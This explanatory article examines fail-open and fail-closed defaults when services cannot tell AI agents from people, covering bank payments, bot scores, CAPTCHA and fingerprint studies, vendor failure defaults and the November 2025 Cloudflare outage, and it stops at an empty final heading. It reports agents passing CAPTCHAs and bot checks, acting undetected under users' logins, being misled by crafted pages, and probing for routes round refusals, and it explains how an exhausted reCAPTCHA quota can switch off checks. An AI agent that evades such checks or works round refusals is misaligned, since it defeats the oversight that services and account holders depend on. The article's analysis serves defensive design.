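# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults when a system cannot tell an AI agent from a human user

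## What do fail-open and fail-closed mean?

An online service, such as a bank, shop or cloud platform, fails open if it allows a request when a check fails or gives no clear answer, and fails closed if it refuses the request. This default determines what happens when the service cannot tell whether a request comes from a person or an AI agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running commands, to carry out a task. Many services treat whoever holds a person's login as that person, which has become unreliable because agents now use the same browsers, accounts and passwords as the people they serve.

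A bank might receive an instruction to pay a plumber $400 from the browser of a customer who logged in ten minutes earlier. The customer may have typed it or may have told an agent to make the payment. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a report on a 2026 conference panel, software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. One panellist, Chris Ward, who heads enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would flag their activity as not his, though he was guessing rather than reporting a test. Faulkner (2026), in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, reports the same difficulty at the banks that work with Darwinium, but Faulkner runs Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, and so has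 a commercial interest in raising concern.

### One payment, three decisions

The bank first has to authenticate the requester, which means establishing which account or identity the person or software that sent the instruction can prove. Authentication relies on a credential, which is anything that proves an identity or a right, such as a password, a key or a code from a phone. The customer gave a password at login, and the bank does not ask for it again at every click, because people who must keep proving themselves find workarounds. The bank's server gives the browser a random secret, usually a cookie, and the browser sends it back with each request. *Session Management*, part of the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the session as running between the service and the customer's software, and continuing on possession of the secret. An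 agent working inside that browser can use the secret too. The rules also call for a timer that ends the session after a period of inactivity, in case the customer has walked away. But any activity resets the timer, so an agent's clicks keep a session alive just as a person's do, until the overall time limit forces a fresh login.

The next step is authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated requester may do. The bank checks whether this account holder may pay from this account and whether $400 is under the daily limit. Those rights belong to the account, so the result is the same whether the customer or the agent sends the request.

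If the agent had come in through a connected app, it would have presented a token, a string issued by a service that grants access to whoever presents it, unless the service has bound it to one holder. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) standardizes the unbound kind, called a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers, and a server rejects requests that go beyond it. The standard defines three error codes, for malformed requests, for tokens that are expired, revoked or otherwise invalid, and for tokens whose scope is too narrow, but none for a valid token presented by an unexpected party.

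The rate limit comes last. It caps how many requests one requester may make in a given time. The bank counts the payment against the customer's account, and a single payment is well under the limit. Counting this way assumes that only one actor uses each credential. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group within this standards body for online login, points out that session management, audit logs and the detection of unusual behaviour all make the same assumption.

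All three decisions are now a clear yes. The $400 leaves the account, and the bank's log lists the customer as the sender.

### Which harm "safe" refers to

Suppose the bank also sends each payment to a fraud-screening server, and the server is down. The bank fails open if it pays the $400 anyway, and fails closed if it holds the money back. Waiting for the server to recover is also failing closed, because the bank is in effect refusing the payment for as long as it waits.

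Security engineers mostly treat failing open as a defect. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines it as responding to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available ones, such as the most permissive access rules. According to the entry, designers usually do this because they want the system to "fail functional", which keeps down administration and support costs. Its example is a network switch, which uses a table of addresses to send traffic only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker floods the table with false entries until it overflows, the switch may start sending all traffic to every machine, so the network still works but an eavesdropper receives everything. Attackers can therefore exploit a system that fails open by causing the failure themselves.

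Still, "less secure" is a judgement about one kind of harm, and electric door locks show that preventing one kind can allow another. A "fail safe" lock opens when the power fails, to protect people who need to get through the door in a fire, while a "fail secure" lock stays shut to protect whatever is behind it. The US National Institutes of Health explains these trade terms for its laboratories in *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020). NIST's glossary makes the same distinction for computers. When a fail safe system fails, it prevents damage to specified data, property and life, but may still compromise security. A fail secure system keeps its secure state, though something may still come to harm.

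A real door need not have a single default. The terms "fail safe" and "fail secure" describe the outside of the door, and most electric locks let people out with or without power, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022). For an ordinary office door, the choice therefore affects only who gets in, and fail secure is much more common. Building codes typically require doors to unlock where the hardware could trap someone, as with electromagnetic locks and elevator lobby doors. Fire-rated stairwell doors must stay latched to hold back fire, but they must also unlock so that people can leave a stairwell filled with smoke. A lock that frees the handle but leaves the latch in place does both. A bank can likewise set different defaults for different actions on the same account, such as showing a balance and sending $400.

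### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

The standard argument for refusing by default is half a century old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure systems, among them "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Their rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access at the outset, and the system spells out the conditions under which someone gets it. (The name is a trap for anyone who comes from door locks. What Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe, a locksmith would call fail secure.)

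Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object, and it is better that the neglected ones stay closed. Second, mistakes in a mechanism that grants permission tend to end in refusals, which are noticed quickly, while mistakes in one that excludes tend to end in access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, suppose one bank keeps a list of customers who may send money abroad, another keeps a list of customers who may not, and a clerk at each bank leaves off a name. At the first bank, a customer who should be able to send money can't, and telephones that afternoon. At the second, a customer the bank meant to stop sends money abroad, and nobody has a reason to telephone.

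This argument is about which errors get found. It does not show that refusals do little harm. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The argument also depends on someone noticing the refusal and complaining, which a person does but an agent may not. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agents and identity, describes agents as liable to probe and try several paths towards a goal, and an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way round. If so, wrong refusals would come to light less reliably than they did in 1975, though I know of nobody who has measured this.

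Another of the eight principles, "complete mediation", applies more directly to the plumber's $400. It requires a check of authority for every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder note implies a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A login session does this, so at ten past ten the bank is still relying on its ten o'clock check that the customer was there.

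### Three ways of not knowing

When a check is broken or out of reach, like the fraud-screening server that is down, the bank's software gets an error or no reply. What it does next depends on the rule, if any, that somebody wrote for that case. The terms fail-open and fail-closed fit this situation best. The OpenID Foundation says that a system that cannot validate the chain of trust behind a credential must fail closed and refuse the request, and must not silently fall back on keys it saved earlier.

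Evidence can be ambiguous even when the check works. Many services compute a bot score, an estimate of how likely a request is to be automated. If the $400 payment scores 55 out of 100, the outcome depends on the score at which the bank has chosen to stop payments, so that threshold acts as the default. Faulkner expects errors on both sides of the threshold, because banks trained their fraud models on years of human sessions. At least the bank has a record of its doubt and can respond with a step-up check, an extra proof such as a confirmation on the customer's phone. For suspected fraud during a session, NIST recommends a new login, an end to the session or a call to support staff.

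In the remaining case, the system has no category for an agent. The bank's system has fields for the account, the session, the amount and the time, but none for "agent acting for this person", so it records a person. This is impersonation, which here means that the agent acts through a person's own credential, with or without that person's permission. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts under a separate grant that names both the person and the agent. The OpenID Foundation holds that under impersonation no audit log can separate the agent's actions from the person's, and that an investigator could not establish afterwards which of them was responsible. Its members describe private equity firms whose AI assistants read email and documents under a partner's login, and insurers whose AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The accounts are second-hand and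 name no firms, but they describe ordinary office software working as designed.

A system with no category for AI agents fails open, even if no one chose that behavior. Defaults apply when a check fails or returns an unclear answer, and here every check succeeds. The password was right, the cookie is valid, the account may pay, and the count is low. Even if a bank refused every payment about which it had the slightest doubt, the agent's $400 payment would still go through, because nothing raises a doubt. Basing access on explicit permission doesn't help either, because the permission the bank grants to the customer extends to whatever presents the customer's credential. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about unnoticed mistakes then applies, since no one is refused, so no one complains, and the log entry looks like all the others.

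Stronger credentials alone do not let a service tell an agent from a human user. Some newer systems cryptographically tie the session secret to one device, which stops a thief who copies the cookie to another computer but does not distinguish the customer from an agent running on the customer's own computer. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, but the service still has no way to record who is acting.

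Software, including browsers, has always acted for people. After login, the system labels everything a program does with the name of a "principal", Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entity accountable for it. A customer who asks an agent to pay the plumber is accountable in this sense, so one could reasonably argue that nothing has failed as far as responsibility goes. But the bank also uses the label as evidence that the customer meant to make this payment, and the label no longer serves that purpose when an agent is acting. A browser submits the form that the customer filled in, whereas an agent works from a broad instruction and picks the payee and the amount itself, or takes them from a web page that someone wrote to mislead it. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the panel that American Banker covered that a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing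 with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A valid session is evidence of only the first of these, and that evidence isn't conclusive.

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder described a user who has access to valuable information but sometimes works under a second principal without that access, to prevent accidents. A bank could adapt this as a remedy by giving the agent its own principal, then checking whether each payment came from the agent or the customer. The bank would have to choose between failing open and failing closed only when that check broke or returned an unclear answer.

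## How reliably can a service tell an AI agent from a person?

To treat an agent's payment differently from a customer's own, a bank must detect that an agent sent it. The bank can use what the requester says about itself, tests such as CAPTCHAs, technical traces of the browser and network, and behaviour such as typing and pointer movement. In experiments published in 2026, behaviour distinguished people from agents almost without error. The other kinds of evidence were less reliable, especially when the agent ran on the user's own computer. These were laboratory experiments, mostly with agents in their default form and small groups of people, so error rates are probably higher among real customers.

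### What the requester says about itself

Each request from a browser includes a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. Nothing verifies the string, but it still helped services filter out scripts, because simple download tools such as cURL send their own names by default.

An AI agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome sends Chrome's user-agent string, which correctly identifies the browser but not whether a person is using it. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and tested them against twelve tools, including six AI agents. One site filtered visitors by user-agent string, and another relied on robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. Each of these defences stopped only one tool,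 the same scraping program, which obeys robots.txt by default. All six agents got through both.

A service can also keep a list of agents that declare themselves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, and sent seven browsing agents to a test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Meta's Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues suspect that Cloudflare recognised it because it had identified itself. If they are right, the controls blocked the only agent that had done so. Some agents now sign their requests cryptographically, which makes a declaration hard to forge, but signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign.

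### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early ones asked visitors to read distorted letters, and machine learning could solve many of the older designs before AI agents appeared. In May 2025, people were still much better than AI models at solving newer designs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) covered 20 types of modern puzzle, leaving out distorted text and simple image recognition because basic programs could already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every AI model tested scored well below that.

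Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user. Futurism reported that a Reddit user had posted screenshots of the agent clicking an "I am not a robot" box on what appeared to be a link-conversion site. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the event as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not done so.

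The test behind a checkbox like this is a background check of the browser's fingerprint and the visitor's behaviour, which may lead to a puzzle if something seems wrong. The screenshots show that one such check, on one site, did not stop the agent, but they don't show how often these checks make errors.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle. On uncluttered pages, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% and the weakest solved 9%. Four of the eight transcribed every distorted text correctly. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus managed it only 55.5% of the time. Opus averaged 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles.

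Song and colleagues then counted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it also looked like a genuine attempt at the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Opus fell from 88% to 24%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 45%. The models often found the right answer but did not produce the movements that the check required. Much of the protection in a modern CAPTCHA therefore comes from the behaviour it records, and less from the puzzle itself. The puzzles ran in a simulator, not on a commercial service, and the AI companies have since released several generations of newer models, so the scores are better read as a minimum.

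Fayolle and colleagues built websites that used real commercial and open-source defences. Two agents that work on the user's own computer, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, passed all nine when they ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. ChatGPT agent solved the CAPTCHA that stopped most of the other agents, but Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, never finished verifying it.

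CAPTCHAs also reject real people. At a 93.3% success rate, people got about one puzzle in fifteen wrong, so a bank that refused everyone who failed once would turn away many of its own customers. The 93.3% and the 90% come from different sets of puzzles, so they don't establish that people are still slightly ahead. But with scores this close, no pass mark separates the two groups. Like a login, a pass applies only to the moment of the test and doesn't show who sends the next request.

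### Traces of the network and the browser

A service sees the internet address a request comes from. It also sees how the requester's software opens an encrypted connection. Each program lists the encryption methods it supports in its own way, and this pattern is called a TLS fingerprint, after the encryption protocol. Once the page loads, a script on it can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and dozens of other details, which together make up a browser fingerprint.

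Scripts used to stand out on all of these. Many ran in data centres, used networking software that no browser uses, or controlled a browser that reported being under automatic control. But these traces were never fully reliable. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) recounts that commercial services blocked basic bots on more than 75% of the sites they protected, but that 45–53% of the traffic from 20 bot services escaped detection in a later test.

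An agent on the customer's laptop uses the customer's home internet address and, if it runs in the customer's copy of Chrome, has Chrome's TLS fingerprint, which reflects how a browser opens a secure connection. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,370 recorded visits to name the tool behind each visit, with "human" as one of the possible answers. It was right 60% of the time from the internet address, 45% from the TLS fingerprint, 93% from the browser fingerprint and 99% from all the signals together. Agents that run in the cloud were the easiest to identify. ChatGPT agent, for example, always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. For most agents on a local machine, the most common TLS fingerprint was one that Chrome also had under human control. Xu and Li (2026) likewise found in *Proof-of-Agentness* that ordinary Chrome had the same network fingerprints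 as several automated set-ups.

The 99% result gives almost no evidence of how often the classifier would mistake a member of the public for an agent, because the only humans in the test were the researchers themselves, browsing on two Linux laptops. One strength of the design is that the local agents ran on the same laptops, so the classifier could not simply learn to recognise the hardware. It used smaller differences instead, such as how the browser answered when a page asked about permission to send notifications.

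Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their 56 human participants, all undergraduates, used their own computers while the local agents ran on the laboratory's. From browser fingerprints alone, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 (a score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms). Most of the confusion was among three agents that produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac, which suggests that the fingerprint identified the Mac rather than the agent. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the separate computers. If one of those agents had run in a student's own browser, its fingerprint might well have matched the student's. The agent that pays the plumber runs in its user's own browser, so the bank would have to rely on incidental settings like those that revealed agents on the two Linux laptops,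 and software updates can change those settings at any time.

### Behaviour

People move a pointer in curves, type unevenly and hesitate. Older detectors looked for scripts that acted instantly or at perfectly regular intervals. An agent chooses its actions more flexibly than a script does, but it usually carries them out through the same kind of automation software, which still leaves detectable signs.

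Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on the same pages. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents filled a text field in one step, and those that typed left less than ten milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and with much more variation.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to classify sessions as human or bot, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated Chrome. Three of the detectors each accepted between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth accepted none. The agent sessions did not closely resemble either category, but the detectors had to assign them to one. When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent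 session in all 30 training runs.

The detector recognised agents by the way automation software produces clicks and pointer events. The researchers had expected to recognise them by a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting, but the four measurements designed to capture it proved unnecessary. A behavioural detector of this kind can identify the tool that operates the browser, but not whether an AI model, a simple script or some other program is controlling that tool.

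Xu and Li compared people, simple bots and agents on three shopping tasks. This table shows their results alongside those of the other two behavioural studies.

| Study | Agents | People | Agents taken for people | People taken for machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 products, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, same tasks | Almost none (F1 0.999) | Almost none |
| Choudhary and colleagues, three categories | 1 agent, 1,025 sessions | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | None | 0.7–1.5% |
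| Xu and Li | 3 agents, 216 visits | 12 people, same tasks | None | 0 of 24 test visits |

The last column matters most to a bank's customers, and it has the least evidence behind it. If a detector makes no mistakes in 24 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 12% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The 24 visits came from only four people, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is greater. Choudhary and colleagues also used human recordings from a different task than the agents performed, one that involved a mouse and no typing. They repeated the analysis without the measurements that depended most obviously on the task, and still caught every agent. This only partly rules out an effect of the task, because people solving a visual puzzle may move a mouse more than people reading a bank statement.

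A detector that mislabels only 1% of people can still be wrong about a large share of the sessions it flags. Suppose a bank has a million sessions a day, 20,000 of them run by agents, and its detector catches every agent but mislabels 1% of people. It would flag 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 human ones, so about a third of the flagged sessions would be human. That share grows as agent sessions become rarer.

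### From the laboratory to real customers

Researchers tune these detectors to the agents they have. The classifier in *FP-Agent* can only assign the label "human" or one of seven product names, and its makers say it isn't designed to identify other agents. Commercial detection also relies on known products. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* presents BotBase, a directory meant to cover all known bots and agents. Such a directory won't include an agent that someone built last week, like the ones the Truist executive put together in ten minutes.

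Detectors can also be less accurate on tasks they weren't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those fingerprints partly described the laboratory's computers. A bank's payment page would likewise be a new task for a detector trained on shopping and forums.

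Detection also takes time. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the purely behavioural one needed about three. A customer who is already logged in can pay a plumber in less time than that. In July 2026 Cloudflare introduced Precursor, which watches a whole session instead of testing the visitor once. Precursor came out after *FP-Agent*, so the finding that one agent in seven was blocked does not apply to it. Cloudflare's documentation, *Precursor*, describes the target as automation that looks legitimate in individual requests but not across a session. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, call bot detection an adversarial game in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

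The people in these studies were students, members of a research institute and volunteers solving puzzles. People who use a password manager also fill a field in one step, and those who navigate by keyboard because of a disability may leave no pointer trail. A detector that treats these signs as evidence of software could make most of its mistakes with these two groups, and an average error rate would not show this.

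Most of the agents were not disguised as human, and disguise helped little when it was used. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of some products often made them easier to spot, because the altered details contradicted one another. Choudhary and colleagues still caught every session after disguising the pointer movements, though only while the agent used the same automation software. In *The End of Trust*, Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue that detectors will still fail as AI improves. They reason that detection worked because convincing imitations of a person took human effort and were therefore rare, and that AI has removed the need for that effort. They offer no measurements, and the agents that people can buy today are still mostly easy to recognise in a laboratory. But that is because their makers have had little reason to imitate human hand movements, which may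 change.

### Automated, authorised or harmful

All these studies are about detecting whether software is operating the browser. The bank mainly wants to know whether the account holder authorised the payment and whether the payment will do harm. Bot scores are often used as a proxy for these, even though they don't measure either one.

Whether a payment is automated, whether it is authorised and whether it is harmful are separate questions. When a customer's agent pays a plumber, the payment is automated, authorised and harmless. A thief who types a stolen password by hand is human but unauthorised, and even a perfect detector of automation would not flag him. A customer whom a fraudster has talked into sending money is also human and did authorise the payment, but still loses the money. If an agent takes the payee's details from a misleading web page, one could argue either way about whether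 the customer authorised that payment by giving the agent the login and the job.

When few customers had software that could do their banking for them, a program at the login page was a fair sign that somebody was trying out stolen passwords. Now the program may be an agent doing a chore for a customer. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of a website that may want to admit an agent booking a train ticket while keeping other bots out. The evidence that Choudhary and colleagues found comes from the automation software, so their detector would not distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's if both used the same software.

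Cloudflare itself has partly moved away from asking whether a visitor is a bot or a human. The title of PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes the company. Its BotBase directory also records how bots and agents behave, and those that abuse the network's trust lose their verified status. Cloudflare can make this judgement about harm without determining who sent each request. The approach works best for an operator whose agents make many visits under one recognisable identity, and much less well for a single agent in one customer's browser.

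Zafar and colleagues go further and propose that services evaluate actions instead of actors. A bank could already do some of this by checking whether $400 is a normal sum for this customer and whether the plumber's account has a history of fraud, regardless of whether a person or an agent made the payment. But the customer may never have asked for an ordinary payment to an honest plumber, and neither the payment details nor the pointer movements show what the customer told the agent to do.

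## What do bot-detection and login systems do when they are unsure?

Website owners write rules that turn bot scores into actions, such as allowing a request, demanding a further test or refusing, and those rules determine what happens to a doubtful request. If the check returns no answer, the outcome depends on a default in the software. Authorization software mostly refuses in that case, while bot checks and web firewalls vary. During a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, one fault led to several different outcomes at once, none of which anyone had chosen.

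### From a score to an action

Cloudflare's Bot Management, a paid product for large customers, scores requests from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means the company is quite certain the request was automated, and 99 means it is quite certain a human sent it. A machine-learning model produces most scores by estimating how likely the visitor is to be human. Cloudflare sometimes assigns a 29 to traffic it has identified as automated but is still assessing.

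Cloudflare's *Bot Management* explains that the product does not block or challenge traffic on its own, so the customer has to write rules. A bank that bought it and wrote no rules would log scores but let everyone in. Rules can differ from page to page, so an owner might challenge low scores at the login page and ignore them on a public blog.

Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, last updated in April 2026, suggests three starting rules. Verified bots, such as search engine crawlers, skip the remaining rules. The site blocks requests that score 1 and sends those that score 2 to 29 a "managed challenge", which legitimate visitors should be able to pass. Cloudflare labels scores of 30 and above "likely human" and advises customers not to challenge or block them. Much of the uncertainty about whether a visitor is human falls in this band, where it has no effect under these rules. For example,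 a $400 payment that scored 55 would go through without a further check, just like one that scored 99.

For pages meant for browsers, the same page also suggests a stricter rule that blocks every request scoring below 30, except those from verified bots. A request that scores 20 would get a test under the first set of rules but be blocked under the stricter one.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores interactions from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction). In *reCAPTCHA v3*, Google gives 0.5 as the default threshold and recommends acting behind the scenes instead of blocking. For example, it suggests that login pages ask visitors with low scores for a second proof of identity or an email confirmation, and that social networks send risky comments to a moderator.

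The scale has 11 levels, but Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* explains that a site without a billing account receives only four of them: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For such a site, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 sort visitors identically. None of the four scores means "unsure". A separate code, LOW_CONFIDENCE_SCORE, marks sites with too little traffic for a good analysis, but it also requires a billing account. A small site without one therefore cannot tell whether a score of 0.7 is based on enough traffic to be reliable.

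Many login systems require a step-up check for visitors with mid-range scores. Descope's *reCAPTCHA Enterprise Connector*, a guide from a company that sells login software, gives an example in which visitors who score 0.7 or more go straight to sign-in, those who score from 0.3 up to 0.7 must enter a code sent by email, and the process ends for anyone lower. With only the four free score levels, 0.3 is the only score that leads to the emailed code.

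The choice of extra check also affects what the service learns. A managed challenge tests again whether the visitor is a bot. An emailed code tests whether the requester can read the customer's email, so it would stop a thief who has only the password but not an agent that the customer has also given access to the inbox.

Cloudflare also uses a cookie to smooth a user's scores across the requests in a session, so it mistakes fewer real people for bots. If a customer and an agent take turns in the same browser, they presumably share that cookie, so the customer's browsing might raise the score of the agent's payment.

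### Requests without a score

Cloudflare marks a request 0 when Bot Management has not scored it, for instance because another feature redirected it first. Cloudflare cautions in its documentation that a 0 does not mean the request is safe or human.

The owner's rule determines what happens to a request with a score of 0, which means it was not scored. The suggested rules block a score of 1 and challenge scores above 1 and below 30, so they let a 0 through. The stricter rule blocks any score below 30, including 0. Two owners who copied their rules from the same page can therefore have opposite defaults for unscored requests, and an owner who wrote "less than 30" was probably thinking about bots, not missing scores.

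A site using reCAPTCHA can lose its scores by exceeding its quota, which is 10,000 assessments a month for an organisation without billing. Google Cloud documents opposite behaviour in this case for the two interfaces for requesting a score. CreateAssessment fails closed, returning an error and no assessment. SiteVerify fails open so that valid users are not blocked. It reports success and a fixed score of 0.9, along with an error message about the quota.

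A score of 0.9 is the highest a site on the free tier can receive. If the site's code reads the score but ignores the error message, every visitor, including bots, looks highly trustworthy for the rest of the month. An attacker who used up the quota early in the month could disable the site's bot check until the next month. Enabling billing removes the monthly cap for both interfaces.

Even the interface that fails closed returns an error instead of a score and does not block the visitor. In a forum reply to Kamijo (2025), whose site needed about 60,000 assessments a month, Cory Kramer of Google explained that the site's own server must decide what to do after the error, including whether to let the visitor through. The outcome therefore depends on how the site's programmers handled that case, and they may not have handled it at all.

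Google has since renamed reCAPTCHA as Google Cloud Fraud Defense. Roy (2026), a Google engineer, writes that it supports agents as "first class users" in the browser. Yet the published codes that explain a score still include one for behaviour that matches an automated agent, so a site owner who sees that code must decide whether to allow the agent.

### When the check does not answer

Large services often rely on a separate server to decide whether to admit a request, and that server can be slow or unreachable. Envoy is a widely used proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on to the service behind it. Its external authorization filter checks with another server before admitting a request. The default time limit for a reply is 200 milliseconds, according to Envoy's *External Authorization*, and if the server is unavailable, Envoy refuses the request unless the operator has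 changed a setting.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the same approach with its load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many machines. An owner can have a load balancer send each request through a web firewall, which filters out attacks and unwanted bots. If the load balancer cannot reach the firewall, it refuses the request by default, according to AWS's *Application Load Balancers*.

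When the service itself is at fault, refusing requests by default blocks people who have done nothing suspicious. Cloudsoft, a consultancy, describes a partial failure of AWS's London region in August 2020, during which about a third of user requests to one application failed over half an hour. Cloudsoft traced the failures to the default of refusing requests.

AWS also refuses requests by default at its AgentCore Gateway, which connects AI agents to the tools they use. If the firewall takes too long to reply, the agent gets the same error as if a rule had blocked it. An agent that would have waited for a fault to clear might instead look for a way around what it takes to be a ban. The operator can tell the two cases apart because the gateway counts requests the firewall blocked separately from requests it never checked. If somebody looks at these counts, they can partly replace customer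 complaints about wrong refusals.

Other firewalls fail open by default. Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* describes a web firewall that lets traffic through when it has errors or is overloaded, so that the site keeps running.

Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, can ask an outside program, called an admission webhook, to approve a change before making it. According to *Dynamic Admission Control*, Kubernetes by default waits ten seconds for a response and then rejects the change. Add-on developers can choose a different setting. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, the guide to one such add-on, shows that version 2.13 set Kubernetes to proceed without KEDA's checks if they did not respond, so an operator who knew only the default would wrongly expect a rejection.

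Kubernetes has no default for a related check, the authorization webhook, which decides whether a user may make a request. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, anyone who sets one up in the configuration file must choose what happens when it fails. "Deny" refuses the request. "NoOpinion" passes it to the next authorizer in the list, and Kubernetes refuses it if none of them approves, so a failed webhook cannot grant access by itself.

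The table gives each check's default when the check returns no response or, for reCAPTCHA, when the site has used up its free quota.

| Check | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy external authorization | Refuse | Set `failure_mode_allow` to `true` |
| AWS load balancer with web firewall | Refuse | Set `waf.fail_open.enabled` to `true` |
| AWS AgentCore Gateway with web firewall | Refuse | Set `failureMode` to `FAIL_OPEN` |
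| Kubernetes admission webhook | Refuse | Set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` |
| KEDA 2.13 admission webhooks | Allow | Set `failurePolicy` to `Fail` |
| Check Point web firewall | Allow | Change "Behavior Upon Failure" in the profile |
| Kubernetes authorization webhook | None | Operator must choose `Deny` or `NoOpinion` |
| Google Cloud CreateAssessment | Error, and the site's code decides | Enable billing to lift the monthly cap |
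| Google Cloud SiteVerify | Success, with a score of 0.9 | Enable billing to lift the monthly cap |

A cached answer can temporarily hide a failure. By default, Kubernetes caches an authorization webhook's approvals for five minutes and its refusals for 30 seconds. A requester may therefore repeat an approved request for up to five minutes, even if the webhook would no longer approve it.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

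Engineers can set a default only for a failure they have thought of. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), who runs Cloudflare, describes a failure the company had not prepared for.

The model that produces Cloudflare's bot scores uses a "feature file", which lists the traits of a request that go into the score. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network to keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The query that listed the features did not specify which part of the database to search, so with the new permissions it found the same features in a second place and listed them again, doubling the size of the file.

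The bot software could load at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so it normally used. The limit was there for speed rather than security, because the software ran faster by reserving memory for that many features in advance. The new file exceeded the limit and caused an error that the software could not handle. Customers' websites began to fail at 11:28.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one, and the two failed differently. The newer proxy crashed and returned error pages to both people and bots. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of 0. Sites on the older proxy that blocked low scores turned away large numbers of real people, while those that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected. By the definitions in Cloudflare's current documentation, a rule that blocked scores below 30 would have stopped everyone, while one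 that blocked only a score of 1 would have stopped nobody.

The fault also affected products that had little to do with bot scores. Cloudflare Access, a login gate for companies' internal applications, rejected most new logins but left existing sessions alone. An AI agent already working in an employee's logged-in browser could therefore have continued, while a colleague trying to log in would probably have been locked out. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its sources of information about senders and kept delivering mail, but it detected spam less accurately.

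Cloudflare's Turnstile test did not load. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their rules, used Turnstile, so most customers who were not already logged in could not log in. A site owner whose bot rule was blocking every visitor might therefore have been unable to turn the rule off.

At first the engineers suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down by coincidence. At 13:05 the engineers switched Access and an internal storage service to the older proxy, where the fault did less damage. They had a good feature file in place by 14:30, and everything was working normally at 17:06.

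A single bad file made some systems refuse everyone, made others refuse only newcomers, and left the email filter running with weaker protection. When the bot model broke, the login gate closed and the email filter stayed open because of how engineers had connected the systems and which errors they had expected. Nobody had decided that the two should fail differently.

### From "fail open" to "fail stale"

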